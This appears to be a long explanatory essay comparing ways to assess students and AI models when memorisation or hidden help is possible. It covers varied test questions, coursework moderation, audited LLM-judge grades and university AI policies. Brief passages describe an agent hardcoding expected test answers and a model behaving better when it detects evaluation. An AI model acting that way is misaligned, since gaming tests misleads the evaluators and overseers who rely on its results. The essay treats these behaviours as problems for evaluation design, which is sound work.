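People are not always right about their own thinking either. A student who adds by rounding might recite the school method when asked how they got the answer. Such errors matter less in a viva, because the examiner mainly wants to know whether the student can justify a choice and apply the idea elsewhere. But an evaluator who suspects contamination needs to know whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out, and the model's explanation may be wrong about this. The hint experiments described earlier found similar gaps in models' written reasoning.

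One sum by an old, small model does not show how often explanations are wrong, and newer models may do better. But evaluators can rarely look inside a model to check its explanation. Answers are more reliable evidence when evaluators can compare them with a source. OpenAI did this when it questioned models about SWE-bench Verified and got them to reproduce the original fixes. This showed that the models had already seen the problems, even if they did not know how they had solved them.

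### Asking a model changed versions of a question

The examiner's other technique, changing a condition, does not depend on the model's account of itself. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a published question but would get only 30% of changed versions right. It will answer the original correctly however often the evaluator repeats it. But if the evaluator asks four changed versions, the model will get all four right less than 1% of the time, assuming the results are independent. A model that can solve 95% of such questions will get all four right 81% of the time, which is about 100 times as often.

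Asking the same question again cannot show whether an answer was memorised. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), researchers gave three models the same questions five times, and no model's score varied by more than 1.6 percentage points under the same instructions. They warned that this stability "should not be confused with correctness". It is not evidence against memorisation either, because a memorised answer may be just as stable.

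*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models by both repeating questions and varying them. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or give 16 correct answers in all.

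The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter test, where every answer had to be right. The difference between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on the stricter test.

A drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than chance would produce, so it need not be a sign of shallow or memorised knowledge. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of tries would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because they repeatedly got the same few questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

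Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for most of the mistakes. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for the test, and models did about as well on the changed versions as on the originals. They attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors, such as miscounting objects. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they rarely failed the other three. Only 8% of wrong answers came from models that solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. This is the closest parallel to a student who recites a prepared answer to a different question. (Another AI model sorted the mistakes into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

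An evaluator therefore has to look at the pattern of mistakes as well as how many there are.

| Original question, repeated | Changed versions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Mostly wrong | A memorised answer, or a change that made the question harder |
| Sometimes right | Sometimes right | Chance, when the task is near the limit of the model's ability |
| Always right | One version always wrong, the rest right | A difficulty in that version, such as a partly hidden object |
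| Always right | Always right | Ability, or training on very similar questions |

To tell whether a lower score reflects memorisation or harder questions, the evaluator needs versions of equal difficulty, as in the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their results probably also understate how reliable models are in everyday use. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time on a single try, but nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times in a row.

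Changing the questions works even better for models than for students, because a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers this way. By contrast, when students at Bar-Ilan retook an exam, their scores rose by a median of 11 points, but Sarne and colleagues could not tell whether the students had learned something or had just been unlucky the first time.

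The method becomes expensive when each task is long. Kelly and colleagues used short questions that models answered without tools. It would cost far more to write four equally hard versions of a software project that takes a skilled person several days, then run each one several times. An evaluator could instead change one requirement after the model has finished and check whether it can adapt its solution, much as an examiner does in a viva. This would test whether the model can work with the solution, but not whether it copied the first version.

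## Correcting unsupervised results with a supervised sample

Questioning every student, or testing a model on several versions of every task, takes a lot of time and money. It is cheaper to collect unsupervised results as usual, estimate their error from a smaller amount of well-controlled evidence, and correct them all accordingly. Exam authorities in Hong Kong and New South Wales adjust schools' marks this way, and AI evaluators do something similar with large sets of grades that are cheap to produce.

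### The gap between coursework and exam marks

Supervised and unsupervised results can differ greatly. Ofqual's 2013 review gives figures for foundation-tier students on AQA's earlier GCSE English course, which still had coursework. These students took easier papers on which C was the highest grade. Among them, 71% got a C for speaking and listening coursework, 56% for written coursework and only 5% for the written exam papers. Students did not receive separate grades for each part, so many of them and their teachers never saw the gap.

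Hidden assistance could explain some of the gap. But the gap was widest in speaking and listening, where a parent could help a pupil prepare but could not speak in the pupil's place.

Ofqual had other explanations. The coursework tasks may not always have been demanding enough, since coursework marks bunched near the top of the range while exam marks were more spread out. Teachers may also have marked generously, as Ofqual found many had done in 2012 under controlled assessment. Coursework tested different skills too, but Ofqual thought this should make some students better at coursework and others better at exams, rather than make students in general do much better on one part.

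Lowering the marks is fair if teachers marked generously. But if the students really did speak better than they wrote, lowering the marks removes credit for an ability that coursework was meant to measure.

### Re-marking a sample

England's exam boards correct only the marking. *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment* (Gill, 2015) describes how one board, OCR, did this. In a school with 16 to 100 candidates, a moderator first re-marked six pieces of work, including those with the highest and lowest marks. If any mark differed from the teacher's by more than the tolerance, the moderator extended the sample to ten pieces or more. The board then fitted a straight line to the two sets of marks and used it to adjust the marks of every candidate in the school, including those whose work the moderator had not seen.

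In Gill's example, the adjusted mark is 0.84 times the teacher's mark plus 3.62. A teacher's mark of 36 out of 40 becomes 34, and a mark of 6 becomes 9.

In June 2012, OCR adjusted marks in 22.5% of the 35,011 cases it moderated (a school with several courses could count more than once). In the adjusted cases, 83% of candidates lost marks and 6% gained some. Teachers and moderators still ranked the work in much the same order, and the correlation between their marks was above 0.95 in 82% of the adjusted cases.

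None of this shows who wrote the work. JCQ's current rules use moderation to make marking consistent across schools, and deal with authorship separately.

### Scaling coursework to the exam

Statistical moderation rescales a school's coursework marks to match a second measure, the same students' results in a supervised exam. Murchan, Shaw and Likhovtseva (2025) explain in *Policy and practice in relation to external moderation of school-based assessment* that OCR's method uses a fitted line but is not statistical moderation, because the adjustment is based on a moderator's opinion of the same work.

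The most common version gives the coursework marks the same mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) as the exam marks. Williamson (2016) reports in *Statistical moderation of school-based assessment in GCSEs* that West Africa and Western Australia use it. Suppose a school's coursework marks have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and its exam marks have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. A coursework mark of 85 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it becomes 60 + 12 × (85 − 80)/5 = 72.

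HKEAA, Hong Kong's exam authority, published a gentler formula in a booklet for schools. It allows coursework marks to be higher than exam marks across Hong Kong as a whole, and raises or lowers a school's average according to how its students did in the exam compared with everyone else. It moves the spread of a school's coursework marks only part of the way towards the spread of its exam marks. In the example, the new standard deviation would be √((5² + 12²)/2), or about 9.2, so the student's 5-mark lead over the school average would grow to about 9 marks instead of 12.

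New South Wales moderates school assessment marks by fitting a curve through three points, according to *Assessment moderation* by NESA, the state's education standards authority. The curve makes the school's average and highest assessment marks equal to its average and highest exam marks, and does the same for the lowest mark where possible. In NESA's example, student B has a school mark of 78 and student C has 75. C beats B in the exam by 80 to 72, but B still has the higher school mark after moderation, by 77 to 74. C overtakes B only in the final result, which gives equal weight to the exam and the school assessment, according to NESA's *Understanding your HSC results*.

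Both authorities keep the school's rank order. HKEAA's reason is that teachers judge their own students reliably but do not know the standards at other schools.

### A student with hidden help

A rank order based on coursework is only as reliable as the coursework. The next table shows coursework marks for a class of five, rescaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as the class's exam marks. In one case everyone works alone, and in the other someone else writes student E's coursework.

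| Student | Exam | Coursework, all alone | After moderation | Coursework, E has help | After moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 88 | 76 | 88 | 68 |
| B | 68 | 84 | 68 | 84 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 52 |
| D | 52 | 76 | 52 | 76 | 44 |
| E | 44 | 72 | 44 | 92 | 76 |

The exam results fix the total coursework marks the class can share. With help, E gains 32 marks and the other four lose 8 each, although their work has not changed. If coursework and exam count equally, E finishes with 60 instead of 44 and overtakes C and D. In a class of 30, each classmate would lose only about 1 mark.

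NESA has a rule that should protect the classmates. When it sets the three points, it leaves out students whose exam marks are much lower than their school marks would suggest. The rule makes sense for a good student who had a bad day, but it would probably also apply to E. Without E, the other four would get back the marks they earned. But NESA also applies the resulting curve to the students it left out. Extending it to E's mark of 92 would give 84, which is even better for E than before.

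Statistical moderation works much better when a whole class has the same help. If a teacher's coaching adds 10 marks to everyone's coursework, the class average rises by 10 and moderation removes the increase. A moderator who re-marked the work could not do this, because the work would be better. Schools also gain nothing by marking everyone generously, so statistical moderation would have removed much of the temptation that English departments faced in 2012.

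A drawback of this moderation is that each student's coursework mark depends on other students' exam results. Williamson gives an example with 12 candidates. If the three weakest drop out of the course, the top candidate's moderated coursework mark rises from 66 to 75 and that of the weakest remaining candidate falls from 28 to 12, even though none of the remaining nine has done anything differently. The method also gives a school no credit for being better at coursework than at exams, so it discards some of the information that coursework was supposed to add.

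Williamson tried ten versions of statistical moderation on the 2015 results of three OCR GCSEs. All of them changed many candidates' grades, even though Williamson kept the overall share of each grade the same. Hong Kong's method changed the fewest. Williamson could not tell whether the new grades were more accurate, because nobody knew the candidates' true ability.

Hong Kong no longer relies on the formula alone. HKEAA's handbook for the 2027 biology exam says staff will compare the statistical result with a review of students' work and follow up any large difference. The handbook deals with authorship separately. Schools may ask a student they suspect to discuss the work or do a related task under supervision. A student proven to have committed serious plagiarism, including with AI, gets zero for the task and drops a level in the subject.

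### Auditing a sample of AI grades

Evaluators of AI systems often ask one language model to grade another's answers, because people cannot check thousands of them. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these grades are generally biased, yet evaluators commonly report them without correction.

An evaluator can correct the average by choosing some tasks at random and grading them carefully. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general form of this method, called prediction-powered inference. The "predictions" here are the cheap grades. The simplest version is:

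corrected pass rate = cheap pass rate on all tasks + (audited pass rate − cheap pass rate on the audited tasks)

Suppose the unsupervised grader passes 82% of all tasks. On the audited sample, it passes 80%, but the careful audit passes only 69%. The grader therefore overstated the sample's pass rate by 11 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all tasks is 82 − 11 = 71%. This is slightly higher than the audit's 69% because the grader passed a smaller share of the audited tasks than of the rest, which suggests that the audited tasks were slightly harder.

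The audit can also use process evidence. If the auditor reads the traces and fails any answer that the agent copied from a website, the 71% is an estimate of how often the agent solved the task without copying the answer.

Evaluators are quickly adopting the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers that apply it to AI evaluation, six of them from 2025 or 2026. Most assume that the evaluator chooses what to audit without looking at earlier results. The new paper extends the method to rankings in which the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which models people should compare next.

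### How precise the corrected score is

Suppose the evaluator audits 200 of 10,000 tasks. The unsupervised pass rate is based on so many tasks that nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the 11-point correction.

Each audited task contributes −1 to the correction if the cheap grader passed the answer but the auditor fails it, +1 if the grader failed the answer but the auditor passes it, and 0 if they agree. If *a* is the share of tasks that contribute −1 and *b* the share that contribute +1, the average is *b* − *a* and the variance is *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)². The standard error of the average over *n* audited tasks is therefore √([*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²]/*n*).

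If the grader's only error is passing bad answers, the auditor overturns 22 of its passes and none of its fails. In that case, *a* is 0.11, *b* is 0, and the standard error is √(0.0979/200), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 75%. The audit alone would have a standard error of 3.3 points, and the evaluator would need to audit about 440 tasks to reduce it to 2.2.

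The cheap grader may also make mistakes in both directions. Each row below gives the same corrected score of 71%.

| Passes overturned | Fails overturned | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 32 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 18 | 3.7 points |

With 58 disagreements, the corrected estimate is less precise than the audit alone, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the cheap grades. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the cheap grades less weight when they agree poorly with the audit. With the numbers in the bottom row, it would give them about 30% of their full weight, producing an estimate of just under 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points.

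### When the correction misleads

The corrected score does not show which of the unaudited passes were wrong. This rarely matters for a benchmark, because the evaluator wants an average. The method is therefore more useful for evaluating AI than for grading exams, where each student needs a fair grade. But someone who plans to use a particular answer still has to check it.

The sample also has to be random. Long traces take hours to read, so evaluators may be tempted to audit mostly short tasks. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and the grader overscores short tasks by 5 points and long ones by 17. Auditing only short tasks would give a corrected score of 77% instead of 71%, and auditing more of them would make the evaluator more confident in the 77% without fixing the error.

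An audit of one model's answers may not be suitable for correcting another model's scores. Fiedler examined how well AI judges graded two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used a single set of audited answers to correct both models' scores, one comparison ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence.

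A model may also behave differently if it can detect that someone will check a task closely. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the sample after the model has finished. Exam authorities cannot do the same, because students know when they are sitting an exam. If the model detects that the whole evaluation is a test, however, all its results may be better than its ordinary work, and auditing them will not reveal the difference.

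An audit of traces may also miss answers that the model memorised in training, so evaluators still need fresh questions like those in GSM1k.

### Estimating how many students had help

Exam boards could use audit sampling to estimate how common hidden assistance is. For example, a board could choose 200 coursework essays at random after students had handed them in, and interview the writers. Ofqual's letters on AI contain no such estimate.

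Some interview results would be wrong, but the board could correct for the errors. Suppose the interviews identify every student whose essay someone else wrote, but also wrongly flag 20% of honest students, roughly the false positive rate when Payan and colleagues tested researchers on their own papers. If 28% of the sample is flagged, the estimated share of students whose essays someone else wrote is (0.28 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

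The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 18% with 200 students, and from about 7.5% to 12.5% with 2,000. The board would first have to measure the interviews' error rates on students whose authorship was certain, since students may do better or worse than researchers. It could use the interviews only for this estimate, since most of the students they flagged would be honest.

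## Judging the product alone and allowing assistance

Some educators would rather allow assistance and judge what people can produce with it. On this view, a ban on AI makes an assessment less realistic, and students who obey the ban lose marks to those who ignore it. The remedies discussed so far all try to prevent assistance, detect it or correct for it.

### The case for allowing help

In the *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) by HEPI, a British higher education think tank, 94% of students said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text directly into that work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Neither figure measures cheating, because many universities now encourage or require some use of AI.

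The best argument for allowing help is that if a course is meant to prepare people for jobs in which they will use AI, skill with AI is part of what its assessment should measure. A closed-book exam would leave that skill out, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. An employer who gives every worker a chatbot may care little about how well they write without one.

When assistance is allowed, the judge knows that candidates may have had help, but their work is no more informative. In the earlier worked example, once every incompetent candidate had help, a pass left the probability of competence at 0.60, and allowing the help would not change that. The task has to be hard enough that people who use AI still get different results. Suppose competent candidates pass a harder task 90% of the time with AI, and the others 40%. Then 540 of the 600 competent candidates and 160 of the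 400 others pass, so the probability of competence after a pass is 540/700, or 0.77. However, "competent" now has to mean competent at working with AI, which may not be what the course was meant to teach.

A certificate for assisted work reflects the AI's ability as well as the person's. If a chatbot alone would score 70 on a task and a student using it scores 72, an employer who has the same chatbot learns little from the 72. An examiner who wants to know what the student added has to compare the student's score with the chatbot's, and has to test the chatbot again whenever a new model comes out.

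### Sydney's secured and open assessments

The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* describes how the university uses supervised assessment for some purposes and allows AI for others.

| | Lane 1, secured | Lane 2, open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To establish what students have learned | To help students learn |
| Main level | The whole degree programme | The single unit of study |
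| Conditions | Secured, in person | Unsecured |
| AI | The examiner decides whether to allow it | Students use it where relevant, with guidance |

A secured assessment can allow AI. An examiner can let students use a chatbot in the room and still know what help they had. The university does not have that knowledge in open assessments, so it does not rely on them to certify anything.

Most assessments at the University of Sydney are open. Students still write traditional essays to practise communication and critical thinking, but the university holds that only a secure format, such as an oral exam, can establish that they have those skills. An oral exam can test the thinking behind an essay but not the ability to write one, which a supervised writing task would test better.

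The university calls the division "deliberately binary" in *TL;DR*, a summary for staff. Secured assessments require graduates to show that they have learned what the course requires, while open ones are where they learn to work in a world full of AI. There is no middle category in which students may use AI to plan an unsupervised essay but not to write it.

The main drawback is that most of a student's work no longer counts as evidence for the degree. *The off-ramp*, an essay by a critic of the approach, argues that this will reverse progress on inclusive education, because only the secured assessments can justify awarding the degree. The objection is serious if those assessments are mostly timed exams, in which some disabled students do worse than their ability warrants. According to *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, Sydney takes adjustments for such students into account when it classifies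 assessments. Whether the adjustments are good enough depends on how each exam works in practice.

Supporters expect the approach to strengthen public confidence. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* predicts that universities that merely tell students how they may use AI could lose employers' trust, and then applicants. The writer calls the two-lane approach "our" own, so the prediction comes from an interested party.

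### Validity before cheating

A university can also justify allowing AI without claiming that AI skills matter. In *Validity matters more than cheating* (2024), Dawson, Bearman and colleagues argue that universities should worry less about whether students broke a rule and more about whether their work shows what they can do.

Dawson and colleagues begin by noting that cheating is hard to define. Universities usually define it by listing forbidden acts, but scholars disagree about what belongs on the list, and some have included reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text. With a long enough list, researchers can report that over 90% of students cheat. Dawson and colleagues then ask why cheating is wrong. If it is wrong because students learn less, then part-time jobs might be wrong too, since they can also reduce learning. They find validity a firmer reason, because a student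 who cheats may graduate without the abilities the degree certifies.

But other things also threaten validity, including universities' measures against cheating. Software that watches students through their webcams may deter some cheats but make the exam harder for honest students with disabilities. Strict rules against collusion may stop students from asking one another for feedback, which is a useful habit at work. Dawson and colleagues therefore want universities to weigh all of a rule's effects, not only the cheating it prevents.

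Dawson and colleagues' most practical conclusion is that universities should not set rules that students will probably break. If an examiner marks essays assuming that nobody used AI, and many students did, the marks will be wrong and the examiner will not be able to tell. An examiner who assumed that everyone had used AI would at least not be misled. The researchers conclude that an assessment is not much use for important decisions if it depends on students not using AI but cannot stop them.

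They would also give no credit for work that fails to show a student's ability, and call this assessment rather than punishment. This may make investigations less hostile, but the university still has to find out which work to discount, and hidden help is no easier to see.

The argument assumes that grades depend on fixed standards, so that one student's undeserved grade does not lower another's. Even then, as Dawson and colleagues acknowledge, graduates who lack the required abilities make everyone else's degree worth less. The harm is more direct when places are limited. A school-leaver who wins a university place with someone else's coursework may take it from an honest applicant, who has good reason to call it cheating.

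### Rules that nobody can enforce

Many universities have tried a middle way with "traffic light" systems, which label each assignment red, amber or green according to how much AI students may use. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call these discursive changes because they consist only of instructions, which students can ignore. A structural change alters the task itself, for example by having students write an essay in a supervised room instead of only telling them not to use AI.

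Drivers obey traffic lights partly because they risk being caught or crashing if they don't. The labels on assignments use the same colours but carry no such risks, and Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". The illusion can do harm because staff who believe that students obey the red label may trust the marks more than they should.

Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, calls that thesis "slightly overstated". Most students want to learn and follow the rules, so stating the rules clearly should help both them and the staff who investigate malpractice. The evidence for this is modest. Dawson and colleagues cite strong evidence that cheating is less common under honour codes, in which students promise not to cheat, but the difference is very small. They knew of no research showing that academic integrity courses,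 which are widespread, reduced cheating.

Carrigan also doubts that the alternatives are practical in large courses. Corbin and colleagues favour assessing the process as well as the product, and linking tasks so that each helps teachers interpret the others. Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, thinks this works only with small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students. Large courses have to collect the evidence through online platforms, where teachers again can't tell who did the work.

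Changing the task works only if the change blocks the kind of help that people use. England's experience with controlled assessment supports this. It was a structural change, with supervised rooms and fixed times, but pupils memorised answers and teachers helped too much. Corbin and colleagues similarly argue that calling an assessment open at Sydney achieves little unless the teacher also redesigns it. Liu, who co-wrote the 2023 article that set out the two-lane approach, has a stake in that judgement.

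### The November 2026 guidance for universities

On 11 November, a week before Ofqual announced its plans for A-level coursework, the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, published *Making AI work for students* (2026) with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. The report draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions. It finds that AI can often complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, that detectors do not reliably identify AI use, and that universities usually cannot establish whether a student followed the university's AI policy.

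The report concludes that secure assessments designed to keep AI out "will often be the most effective". It also supports realistic tasks in which students use AI, provided that staff design them carefully enough to remain valid and reliable. In a blog post also called *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations, give the example of the University of Bath, which requires each assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free setting or to be designed on the assumption that students will use AI. Sydney's division is slightly different because examiners there can allow AI in secured assessments.

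None of this requires universities to hold more exams, but the OfS's *Regulatory framework* already requires each assessment to be "valid and reliable" as a condition of registration. In *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the OfS explains that it wrote a guide to effective practice because institutions had asked how such conditions apply to AI. A university that keeps grading take-home essays as if students had written them alone may now find the registration condition harder to meet.

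Much of the argument that followed was about exams. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the regulator was urging universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said that going back to in-person exams across a whole institution would be "the worst thing we could do". According to the summary in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), she argued that such exams are a poor test of students' skills.

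In *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams*, Turner (2026) quotes Josh Freeman of the OfS as saying that many current assessments "just aren't fit for purpose". (The headline names the wrong regulator.) Freeman's example was a take-home essay that staff check with an AI detector. He was also concerned that students who can pay for better AI may get better grades. Open assessment has the same fairness problem unless the university gives everyone the same tools. HEPI found that only 38% of students said their institution provided AI tools.

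The two sides are closer than they appear in the headlines. Coate objected to making exams the policy for a whole institution, and the OfS recommended presentations, performances and practical tests as well as exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, supports the regulator's position but warns academics not to read it as permission to abandon coursework. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, found the conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more help carrying them out, since universities have little money for redesigning courses.

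Exams do not guarantee security either. Dawson and colleagues cite a study that found more cheating involving another person in exams than in assignments. A university that moves an essay into an exam hall still has to check identities and watch for phones.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Universities need secured assessments because a degree certifies a person's ability. Someone who needs only a sound piece of work can sometimes ignore who produced it, most clearly in mathematics.

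On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe spins, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, ordinary space extended to infinitely many dimensions, with complex coordinates) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

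According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published in December by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so the result would be the same if a student had found the proof or a model had copied it.

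People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In the ordinary plane, a quarter turn moves every line through the centre onto a different line, so the only subspaces it leaves invariant are the centre point and the whole plane. If a formal statement had wrongly allowed real numbers and two dimensions, this example would have passed the checker without settling the intended problem. But checking a statement and its definitions is usually much easier than checking a proof, and it does not require knowing who wrote either.

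The proof alone does not show how much of the work the model did. As with First Proof, establishing that requires evidence about the process, and here the main evidence is Anthropic's own account.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests resemble proof checking in that a computer runs them and the author's identity doesn't affect the result, but they check only the cases that someone thought to include. A test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order will pass a program that deletes the whole list.

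More tests help up to a point. If a program handles 1,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.3%. That limit does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker, who will not choose them at random. The tests also don't show whether another programmer could understand the code, or whether its author had the legal right to submit it.

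The process can therefore matter even to a buyer who doesn't care about the producer's ability. Suppose an agent reads the tests and writes code that returns the expected answers for those inputs alone. The code would pass every test, but the trace would show where the agent got the answers. OpenAI found lax tests in SWE-bench Pro, so even tests that specialists wrote to compare models can accept incorrect code.

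A developer can reduce the gap by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. The proof is as reliable as any other, but someone still has to write a specification that includes everything that matters. The sorting program's specification would have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. Biologists can check the finding without knowing how the agents made it, by looking for the same sequences and testing the enzymes in a laboratory.

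The dispute is about who deserves credit for Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

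Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If this is correct, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents in the most obvious ways. Two groups that search the same databases for similar systems may also find the same one independently, just as two GCSE students could write matching programs without copying.

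But Anthropic's answer does not settle how much human guidance Claude had. A biologist could have contributed a lot without seeing any of Copenhagen's work, by telling the agents which enzymes to look for or by picking one promising result from hundreds. Anthropic could therefore be right about the transcripts and still have given Claude too much credit.

The best evidence would be the instructions that people gave the agents and the traces of the search. The agents may have produced nearly 20,000 hours of traces, too much for anyone to read in full. The instructions should be far shorter, and an outside biologist could compare them with the finding. The Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude could show what the team knew and when, but not whether any of it reached Anthropic's search.

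People who want to use the enzymes don't have to wait for the dispute to end. But the dispute matters a great deal to the scientists who want credit, and to anyone who cites the discovery as evidence that AI can do biology with little human help.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Organisations that accept work from strangers often cannot tell how much of it AI produced, and many no longer have time to judge every product carefully. arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before formal review, had this problem in 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

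On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* calls the limit a stopgap response to AI. Moderators can apply the limit without deciding whether AI wrote a paper, so it avoids false accusations. It also gives prolific submitters a reason to choose their best work. But it treats a careful researcher with three good papers more harshly than someone who posts two bad ones, and five co-authors who take turns submitting could still post ten papers a month.

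Submissions rose 4.4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. Numbers that double in two years grow by about 3% a month on average, so there is no sign yet that the limit slowed the growth. One month is weak evidence, because submissions vary with the academic year and might have risen faster without the limit. But if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month, the limit cannot slow it much.

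### Disclosure and responsibility in open-source projects

Open-source software projects, which also accept work from strangers, have tried several kinds of rule. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, announced in 2025 that it would decline code believed to come from AI. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do this for a model's output.

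Corbin and colleagues would call this kind of ban a discursive change. It gives honest contributors a clear rule and lets the project reject obvious cases, but the project will often fail to notice when a contributor edits AI-generated code and doesn't disclose it.

The Linux kernel project instead allows AI help and, in its guidance *AI Coding Assistants*, tells contributors to disclose it by naming the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and that person must review the code and take full responsibility for it. The disclosure depends on honesty, as it does for students, but even if a contributor hides the AI's part, the signature gives the project a named person to hold responsible for faults.

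LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, also requires contributors to read and review AI-generated code before submitting it. They must be able to answer questions about it, much like students in a viva. This is worthwhile even if the reviewer doesn't know who wrote the code, because someone who understands it can help repair it later.

Review still takes time, and AI has made submissions much easier to produce than to check. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They stopped paying in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports, a lot of them AI-generated. People could still report flaws, but no longer had a financial reason to send in reports they had not checked.
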